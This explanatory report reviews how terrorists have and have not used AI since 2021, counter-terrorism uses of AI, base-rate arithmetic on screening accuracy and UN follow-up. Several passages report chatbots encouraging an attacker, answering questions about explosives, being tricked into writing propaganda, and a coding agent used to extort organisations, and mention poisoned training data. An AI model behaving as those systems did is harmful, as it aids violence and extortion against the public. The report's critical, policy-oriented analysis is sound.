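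The May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, is closer to the subject because the FBI called it terrorism. The bomb killed the bomber, Guy Bartkus, and injured four other people. In a complaint against a man accused of supplying him with chemicals, federal investigators stated that Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about explosives. The man died in custody soon afterwards, so the evidence was never tested at trial. If the complaint is right, Bartkus got information from the program but still depended on another person for his materials.

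| Case | What AI did | Did it change the outcome? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor, 2021 | Encouraged the attacker | Possibly his resolve; the plan came first | Messages shown in court |
| Las Vegas, 2025 | Answered questions during planning | Probably little | Police records; OpenAI's reply |
| Palm Springs, 2025 | Reportedly answered questions about explosives | Unknown | A complaint that no court tested |

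Asking a chatbot also leaves a record that can expose the attacker. In all three cases, investigators found the conversations only afterwards. But Europol describes two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives in September 2025 and were detected through their internet searches. A chatbot company could in principle notice similar questions.

AI companies publish reports on how people misuse their products, and the most striking cases so far involve criminals and states. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, a system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Such reports cover only what a company detects, and Van der Veer's warning applies to them because a company may gain from looking vigilant, or from playing down its product's part in an attack, as OpenAI had reason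 to do after Las Vegas.

### Drones without much AI

Armed groups have gone much further with drones. The UN Security Council's monitors report that Islamic State West Africa Province, an ISIL affiliate, carried out seven drone attacks between January and October 2025, compared with one in 2024. It assembled drones from parts bought on the open market and was expecting 25 more from Sudan. Jama'a Nusrat ul-Islam wa al-Muslimin (JNIM), the Al-Qaida affiliate in Mali, was training its members to arm drones. Al-Qaida's branch in Yemen was trying to extend its drones' range beyond 5 to 10 kilometres. In 2026 the Pakistani Taliban set up what they called an air force, according to a summary of the monitors' next report, *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

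This supports the 2021 argument that groups adopt a technology quickly once they can buy it ready-made, but it does not yet support the fear of drones that select their own targets. The UN Security Council's monitors discuss the drones' range, payload and supply in their section on weapons, and they mention AI only in connection with Al-Shabaab's communications. Drones are also still a small part of the violence. The seven attacks in West Africa were among more than 500 by the same group, and JNIM imposed a fuel blockade on Mali's capital by attacking tanker convoys on the roads.

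### Forecast and outcome

The table compares the sixteen uses with the cases above and with the threat overviews by the UN Security Council's monitors and Europol.

| Use forecast in 2021 | Record by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes and other manipulated content | In regular use |
| Online social engineering; fake online identities | Partly: bots and chatbots help with recruitment |
| Drones with facial recognition | Drones are spreading, but the overviews do not mention facial recognition |
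| Surveillance | Al-Shabaab uses drones for it; no mention of AI |
| The six kinds of cyberattack | Criminals and states have used AI; the overviews mention no terrorist case |
| Morphed passports; audio deepfakes for fraud; cryptocurrency trading | No case in the overviews |
| Autonomous vehicles; genetically targeted weapons | No case in the overviews |

Propaganda is the clearest match between the threat report and the record since 2021, though the report gave it only a single entry. The record contains no case of morphed passports, the experts' favourite scenario. But a forged passport that works leaves little trace, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against the threat than the lack of driverless car bombs.

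Some groups have had little need for AI to raise money. JNIM reportedly received about $50 million for a single hostage in 2025. ISIL's branch in Afghanistan collects cryptocurrency, but it lost control of about $100,000 when the people with access to the digital wallets were arrested, which gives little reason to think it was about to adopt automated trading. Europol found that structural links between terrorists and criminal networks did not appear widespread in the EU, although the two occasionally worked together. This weakens the 2021 argument that terrorists would buy AI from criminals.

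UNICRI and UNCCT assumed that a terrorist group would have to build an AI tool, hire someone who had one or steal it. Within two years of their report, companies were offering general-purpose chatbots to anyone with a phone, often free, so groups did not need criminals to supply them. A chatbot is accessible, cheap, simple, portable and easy to hide, so it meets most of the criteria on Cronin's first list, which AI had failed in 2021. Its effectiveness is still disputed. The business figures on failed projects are also no longer relevant, because a chatbot user has no project to complete. Translation, one of the main uses the UN monitors report, is not among the sixteen.

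Chatbots also make it harder to separate use from abuse. An extremist who tricks a chatbot into writing propaganda is putting it to malicious use, but does so by deceiving a system that someone else runs, which the threat report calls abuse. Patel's prediction was therefore partly right, but for a reason he did not give.

### Convenience or new capability

Sceptics reply that AI has so far helped terrorists do faster what they could already do, such as writing, translating and searching. The monitoring team's remark about the lack of a step change supports this view, as do OpenAI's account of Las Vegas and Cisco Talos' findings on novices. A lack of information also seldom stops an attack. A would-be bomber still needs materials, secrecy and the will to go through with it.

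This is a fair description of the public record up to the end of 2025, but a weaker reason to expect the same in future. A tool that is only a convenience for a large organisation can give a small one a new ability. For example, a media team with no French speaker can now publish in French. Propaganda is also a significant activity. The secretariat of the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee describes it as part of how groups recruit, raise money and govern territory, according to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026).

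The argument from convenience is weakest for cyberattacks. In 2021, experts attributed ISIL's poor record in cyberattacks partly to its lack of skill, which a coding agent supplies. In the Anthropic case, one criminal did work that would once have taken a team. But the UN Security Council's monitors report that ISIL and Al-Qaida were still appealing for computer experts to join them in late 2025, which suggests that the groups did not yet think AI could replace such people. The official assessments also lag behind the technology. The monitors' report stops at 15 December 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since then.

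## What the reports recommend, and the dispute over AI as a counter-terrorism tool

UNICRI and UNCCT had little evidence of terrorists using AI, so most of their recommendations at the end of *Algorithms and Terrorism* are for governments, companies and researchers to learn more and talk to one another. The recommendations fall into six groups.

| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Research | Monitor how terrorists adopt AI; assess the threat of attacks on AI systems, especially in critical infrastructure; review the law; study how AI combines with biotechnology and other fields |
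| Cooperation | Bring all regions into the discussion, along with civil society, human rights experts and gender advisers |
| Awareness | Inform officials, companies and students about possible misuse, without exaggerating it |
| Capacity-building | Improve everyone's ability to recognise and respond to the threat; share experience |
| Policy and guidance | Develop guidelines for responding to AI-enabled attacks; explore regulation and certification of AI systems |
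| AI for counter-terrorism | Explore AI as a defence, particularly against radicalisation; map the field; put human rights at the centre |

Only a few of these recommendations describe work that someone could finish and others could check. The most concrete is certification, which could require a manufacturer to show that its system withstands attempts to deceive or corrupt it. Certification would be useful even if terrorists never attacked AI systems, because criminals and pranksters do. But UNICRI and UNCCT recommend only exploring the idea, and they do not say which systems a scheme should cover or who should run it. The response guidelines, the map of the field and the study of attacks on infrastructure are also fairly specific. Most of the others, such as improving the capacity of "all stakeholders", are too general to test.

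UNICRI and UNCCT state that the order of the recommendations implies no priority. They set no deadlines and rarely say which organisation should act, so it is hard to judge later whether anyone followed the advice. The recommendations also have little connection to the ratings from the expert meeting, and none mentions morphed passports, the scenario that scored highest.

### Why South and South-East Asia

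The companion report covers the last of the six groups, AI as a defence. UNICRI and UNCCT wrote it for South and South-East Asia because these regions had established terrorist groups and a young population, with more than 70% of people under 40, that was moving online quickly. Over 1,500 people from the two regions reportedly travelled to ISIL's territory. In Singapore, ISIL's online propaganda had radicalised 19 of the 21 citizens held for terrorism-related activity between 2015 and 2018. By contrast, a former Malaysian home affairs minister attributed only about 17% of ISIL recruitment in his country to social media.

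South Asia and South-East Asia were better represented than in the threat report. The Indian and Sri Lankan police, Malaysia's human rights commission and Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation sent participants to a separate online meeting on 18 March 2021. But most of the tools that UNICRI and UNCCT describe come from Europe and the United States.

### Six uses of AI

**Forecasting terrorist activity.** A forecasting program looks for patterns in past behaviour and projects them forward. UNICRI and UNCCT thought this would remain of "very limited value" for predicting what one person will do, but they were more hopeful about forecasts for groups. In a 2013 study, researchers gave a program data on the history and ideology of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the Mumbai attacks. The program derived rules linking the group's circumstances to its later behaviour, and the researchers used them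 to suggest policies that might reduce its attacks. UNICRI and UNCCT warned that such results are probabilities and fall short of evidence an agency could act on.

Software can look for signs of radicalisation, such as certain words in posts or repeated searches for extremist material. The European Union funded one such system, RED-Alert, which ended its test phase in 2020. Police who tried it said it was much better than their existing tools, but nobody had shown that it worked outside a trial. UNICRI and UNCCT see value in using such software to help analysts, but also "very serious ethical concerns". They are less critical of this use than of forecasting, although deciding that someone is at risk of radicalisation is also a prediction about an individual.

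One way to detect disinformation is to look for automated accounts, which tend to post on a narrower range of topics than people do. Another is to classify the content itself. Researchers in Sri Lanka trained a model on as few as 1,600 articles and reported up to 97% accuracy across a million. UNICRI and UNCCT call such results promising, but a 3% error rate would still mean 30,000 misclassified articles.

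To moderate content, platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known propaganda and use trained models to look for new material. After the Christchurch attack in 2019, people tried to upload copies of the gunman's video to Facebook 1.5 million times in 24 hours, far too many for human moderators to handle alone. Fingerprints suit this problem because the platform already knows what it is looking for. Detecting new material is harder, since a model trained on one group's propaganda may miss another's. UNICRI and UNCCT conclude that people must still oversee the review of content and the decision to remove it.

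In 2016 the British company Moonshot and Google's Jigsaw unit tested a counter-messaging approach called the Redirect Method. It showed advertisements to people whose searches suggested an interest in ISIL, and the advertisements led to videos that rebutted the group's propaganda. Viewers watched more than half a million minutes. UNICRI and UNCCT find this encouraging but admit that the effect is difficult to measure. Viewing time doesn't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

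**Sifting data.** The attackers in Berlin in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 were already in the authorities' records, and AI can help investigators find connections in large collections of files and video. German police tested facial recognition at a busy Berlin railway station in 2017 and 2018 and reported favourably on it. UNICRI and UNCCT are most confident about this use of AI, though they note that rights groups fear facial recognition will reinforce existing police bias. They do not mention that an investigator who starts with a suspect or a case searches a much smaller group than one who screens the public, so fewer innocent people can be wrongly flagged.

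### What 99.995% accuracy means

UNICRI and UNCCT's examples of moderation include a British program that could reportedly recognise ISIL propaganda with 99.995% accuracy. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* (2018), tests showed that the program could detect 94% of the group's propaganda with 99.995% accuracy. UNICRI and UNCCT leave out the 94% figure, so a reader could think the program misses almost nothing, when it misses six propaganda videos in every hundred. The 99.995% figure describes how rarely the program wrongly flags other videos, about 50 in a million chosen at random.

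The Home Office also said that only 50 videos in a million would need human review. It and the developer, ASI Data Science, later admitted to Channel 4 FactCheck, a British broadcaster's fact-checking service, that this was wrong. Reviewers would have to check every flagged video to find the mistaken flags. If the million included 100 ISIL videos, the program would flag 94 of them and about 50 others, for a total of about 144, and nearly two-thirds of the flags would be correct. If the million included only ten ISIL videos, about one flag in six would be correct.

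High accuracy is also easy to achieve when a program has to detect something rare. One that never flagged anything would correctly classify 99.99% of the videos in the first example.

The random sample probably also made the program look more accurate than it is, because most videos look nothing like ISIL propaganda. The developer could not tell Channel 4 whether the program made more mistakes with footage of the Syrian war. YouTube's software had already deleted videos by Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, after misclassifying his research as extremist material.

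The same arithmetic gives much worse results for a tool that screens people. Suppose an agency screens one million people, of whom 100 are at risk of turning to terrorism, and its tool correctly classifies 99% of those at risk and 99% of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

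Only about one flagged person in 102 is at risk. For half the flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only one in 10,000 people who are not at risk. Even 99% accuracy is a generous assumption, since researchers do not agree on how radicalisation works.

An agency could fairly reply that a flag is only a reason to look more closely. The tool has narrowed a million people to about 10,000, and a second check of the same quality would leave about 98 people at risk and 100 who are not. But this works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and an analyst who reads the same posts as the program may well make the same mistakes. At one working day each, the checks would also occupy about 46 analysts for a year.

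The agency could instead raise the score needed for a flag, but it would then miss more of the people it was looking for. UNICRI and UNCCT explain this trade-off clearly, but they do not work out how it is affected by the rarity of terrorists, and that rarity is the main reason to doubt mass screening.

### Legal and technical obstacles

UNICRI and UNCCT object most firmly, on legal grounds, to tools that monitor social media in real time to find leads. They consider these tools too intrusive for human rights law to allow, because most of the people monitored are innocent, but they accept that AI may help police analyse data they have collected lawfully. Their objection is difficult to reconcile with their earlier praise for RED-Alert, whose full name begins "Real-time Early Detection". Counter-messaging raises a separate legal problem, because steering someone towards chosen videos could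 amount to manipulation. States may limit what people express under certain conditions, but they may never interfere with what people think.

Countries also have no agreed definition of terrorism. A model learns from examples that people have labelled, so it reproduces their definition. If a government labels its critics as terrorists, software trained on those labels can help it find more critics. UNICRI and UNCCT acknowledge this danger and note that some countries in the two regions have contentious human rights records.

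Bias can also enter unintentionally through the data. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The results of many modern systems also cannot be explained in terms a defendant could challenge, which may make them unusable in court.

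Language is a particular difficulty in Asia, where people speak roughly 2,300 languages but developers have focused on a few, especially English. Before the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, Facebook's software failed to recognise hate speech in local posts. A tool tested in English could therefore perform much worse in the places UNICRI and UNCCT were writing for.

Their recommendations address most of these problems and are more specific than those in the threat report. Agencies should assess a tool's effect on human rights before deploying it and throughout its use. A trained person should make the final decision, independent experts should examine sensitive datasets, and oversight bodies should have enough technical knowledge to understand what they inspect. For the regions, UNICRI and UNCCT recommend shared databases, a forum for exchanging experience, and tools suited to local languages.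 They again set no priorities, and do not say what should happen if a government wants the tools but has no independent body to oversee them.

### Agencies and rights advocates

The agencies first point to the volume of terrorist content online. On a single day in 2020, Europol and 17 countries identified 1,906 links to such content on 180 platforms and websites. Speed also matters, because a third of the links to ISIL propaganda appeared within an hour of its release, according to research cited by the Home Office. UNICRI and UNCCT add that an agency unable to keep up may fail to stop a deadly plot. In *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, McKendrick (2019) argues that using AI in this way "is not inherently wrong" and proposes conditions under which democracies could do so legitimately. Some supporters expect AI to improve privacy,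 because software would examine most personal data and people would see less of it.

Rights advocates doubt that governments will respect such conditions. Global Issues' *Counter-terrorism 'rhetoric' used to justify rise of surveillance technology* (2023) reported that Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, called counter-terrorism the "foil, muse and cover" for high-risk technologies. Her successor, Ben Saul, published a position paper on AI in October 2025. The UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), a note for a discussion of that paper, warns that companies and other promoters of AI may overstate its benefits.

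Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, argues that safeguards cannot adequately reduce some of the risks, and that governments should show they can comply with human rights law before they design or deploy such systems. The companion report from UNICRI and UNCCT takes a less strict approach, under which an agency can develop its tools and safeguards together. The difference matters most in countries with weak courts, where someone wrongly flagged may never find out or have anywhere to complain.

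UNOCT's own work is part of the dispute. It leads a programme that offers governments goTravel, software for checking passenger data. Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, an article by staff of Privacy International and the monitoring group Statewatch, reports that the programme has no human rights oversight of its own and relies on national systems of redress. It also cites Ní Aoláin's finding that the UN introduced the programme without due regard to its own policy on human rights checks. The case suggests that UNOCT has found it hard to follow the kind of advice it gives others. It doesn't show harm from AI, because the software did not include AI, though the UN has said a later version might.

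The article also criticises legal exemptions. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, and it sets looser rules for police and border agencies. Governments are likely to rely on these exemptions when they use AI against terrorism, so the people most exposed to the risks could have the least protection.

### What the UN bodies did next

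Most of the follow-up has been guidance and training. In 2023, UNICRI and INTERPOL published a toolkit for the responsible use of AI by police. The following year they launched two projects, AI-POL and CT TECH+, with the European Union and UNOCT, according to the United Nations' *From Emerging Tech to Responsible AI* (2024). By December 2025 the projects were supporting 13 countries. Digital Watch's *AI governance takes focus at UN security dialogue* reported that UNOCT also planned a February 2026 launch for the UN's first practice guide on AI and preventing violent extremism.

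On 10 December 2025, India and the United Arab Emirates held an event with UNICRI and UNOCT at UN headquarters in New York. Participants watched a demonstration of deepfake detection, and speakers discussed attacks on AI systems and corrupted training data, both of which the threat report had identified as subjects for research. In 2021, UNICRI and UNCCT had advised agencies to develop their own technical capacity where possible, to keep full control of their systems. But according to UNICRI's *Building Operational Capacities for the Use of AI in Counter-Terrorism* (2025), speakers in New York encouraged countries to work with outside laboratories instead of building extensive infrastructure themselves. This is cheaper and probably more realistic for small agencies, but it makes them more dependent on outsiders to explain and correct the tools.

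UNICRI addressed South-East Asia again in *Thinking in Alternatives*, which followed a workshop in Singapore in early December 2025. In announcing it, UNICRI (2026) emphasized AI less than the companion report had, and highlighted investigation using public sources and moderation by communities who know the local language and culture. It also noted that platforms around the world had relaxed their moderation policies, which weakens any plan that depends on their cooperation.

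Member states have made less progress on common rules. In 2024 the General Assembly called on them to refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Assembly could have applied this principle to counter-terrorism when it reviewed the UN's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, as it does every two or three years. But on 1 July 2026 the review went to a vote for the first time in the strategy's 20-year history. The Assembly adopted it by 140 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against and Japan abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. Saul (2026) writes in *A House Divided* that states could agree only to carry over the 2023 text, despite many detailed proposals for changing it. That text already encouraged governments to make more use of AI against terrorism, and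 the Assembly added none of the safeguards that Privacy International and Statewatch staff had proposed.
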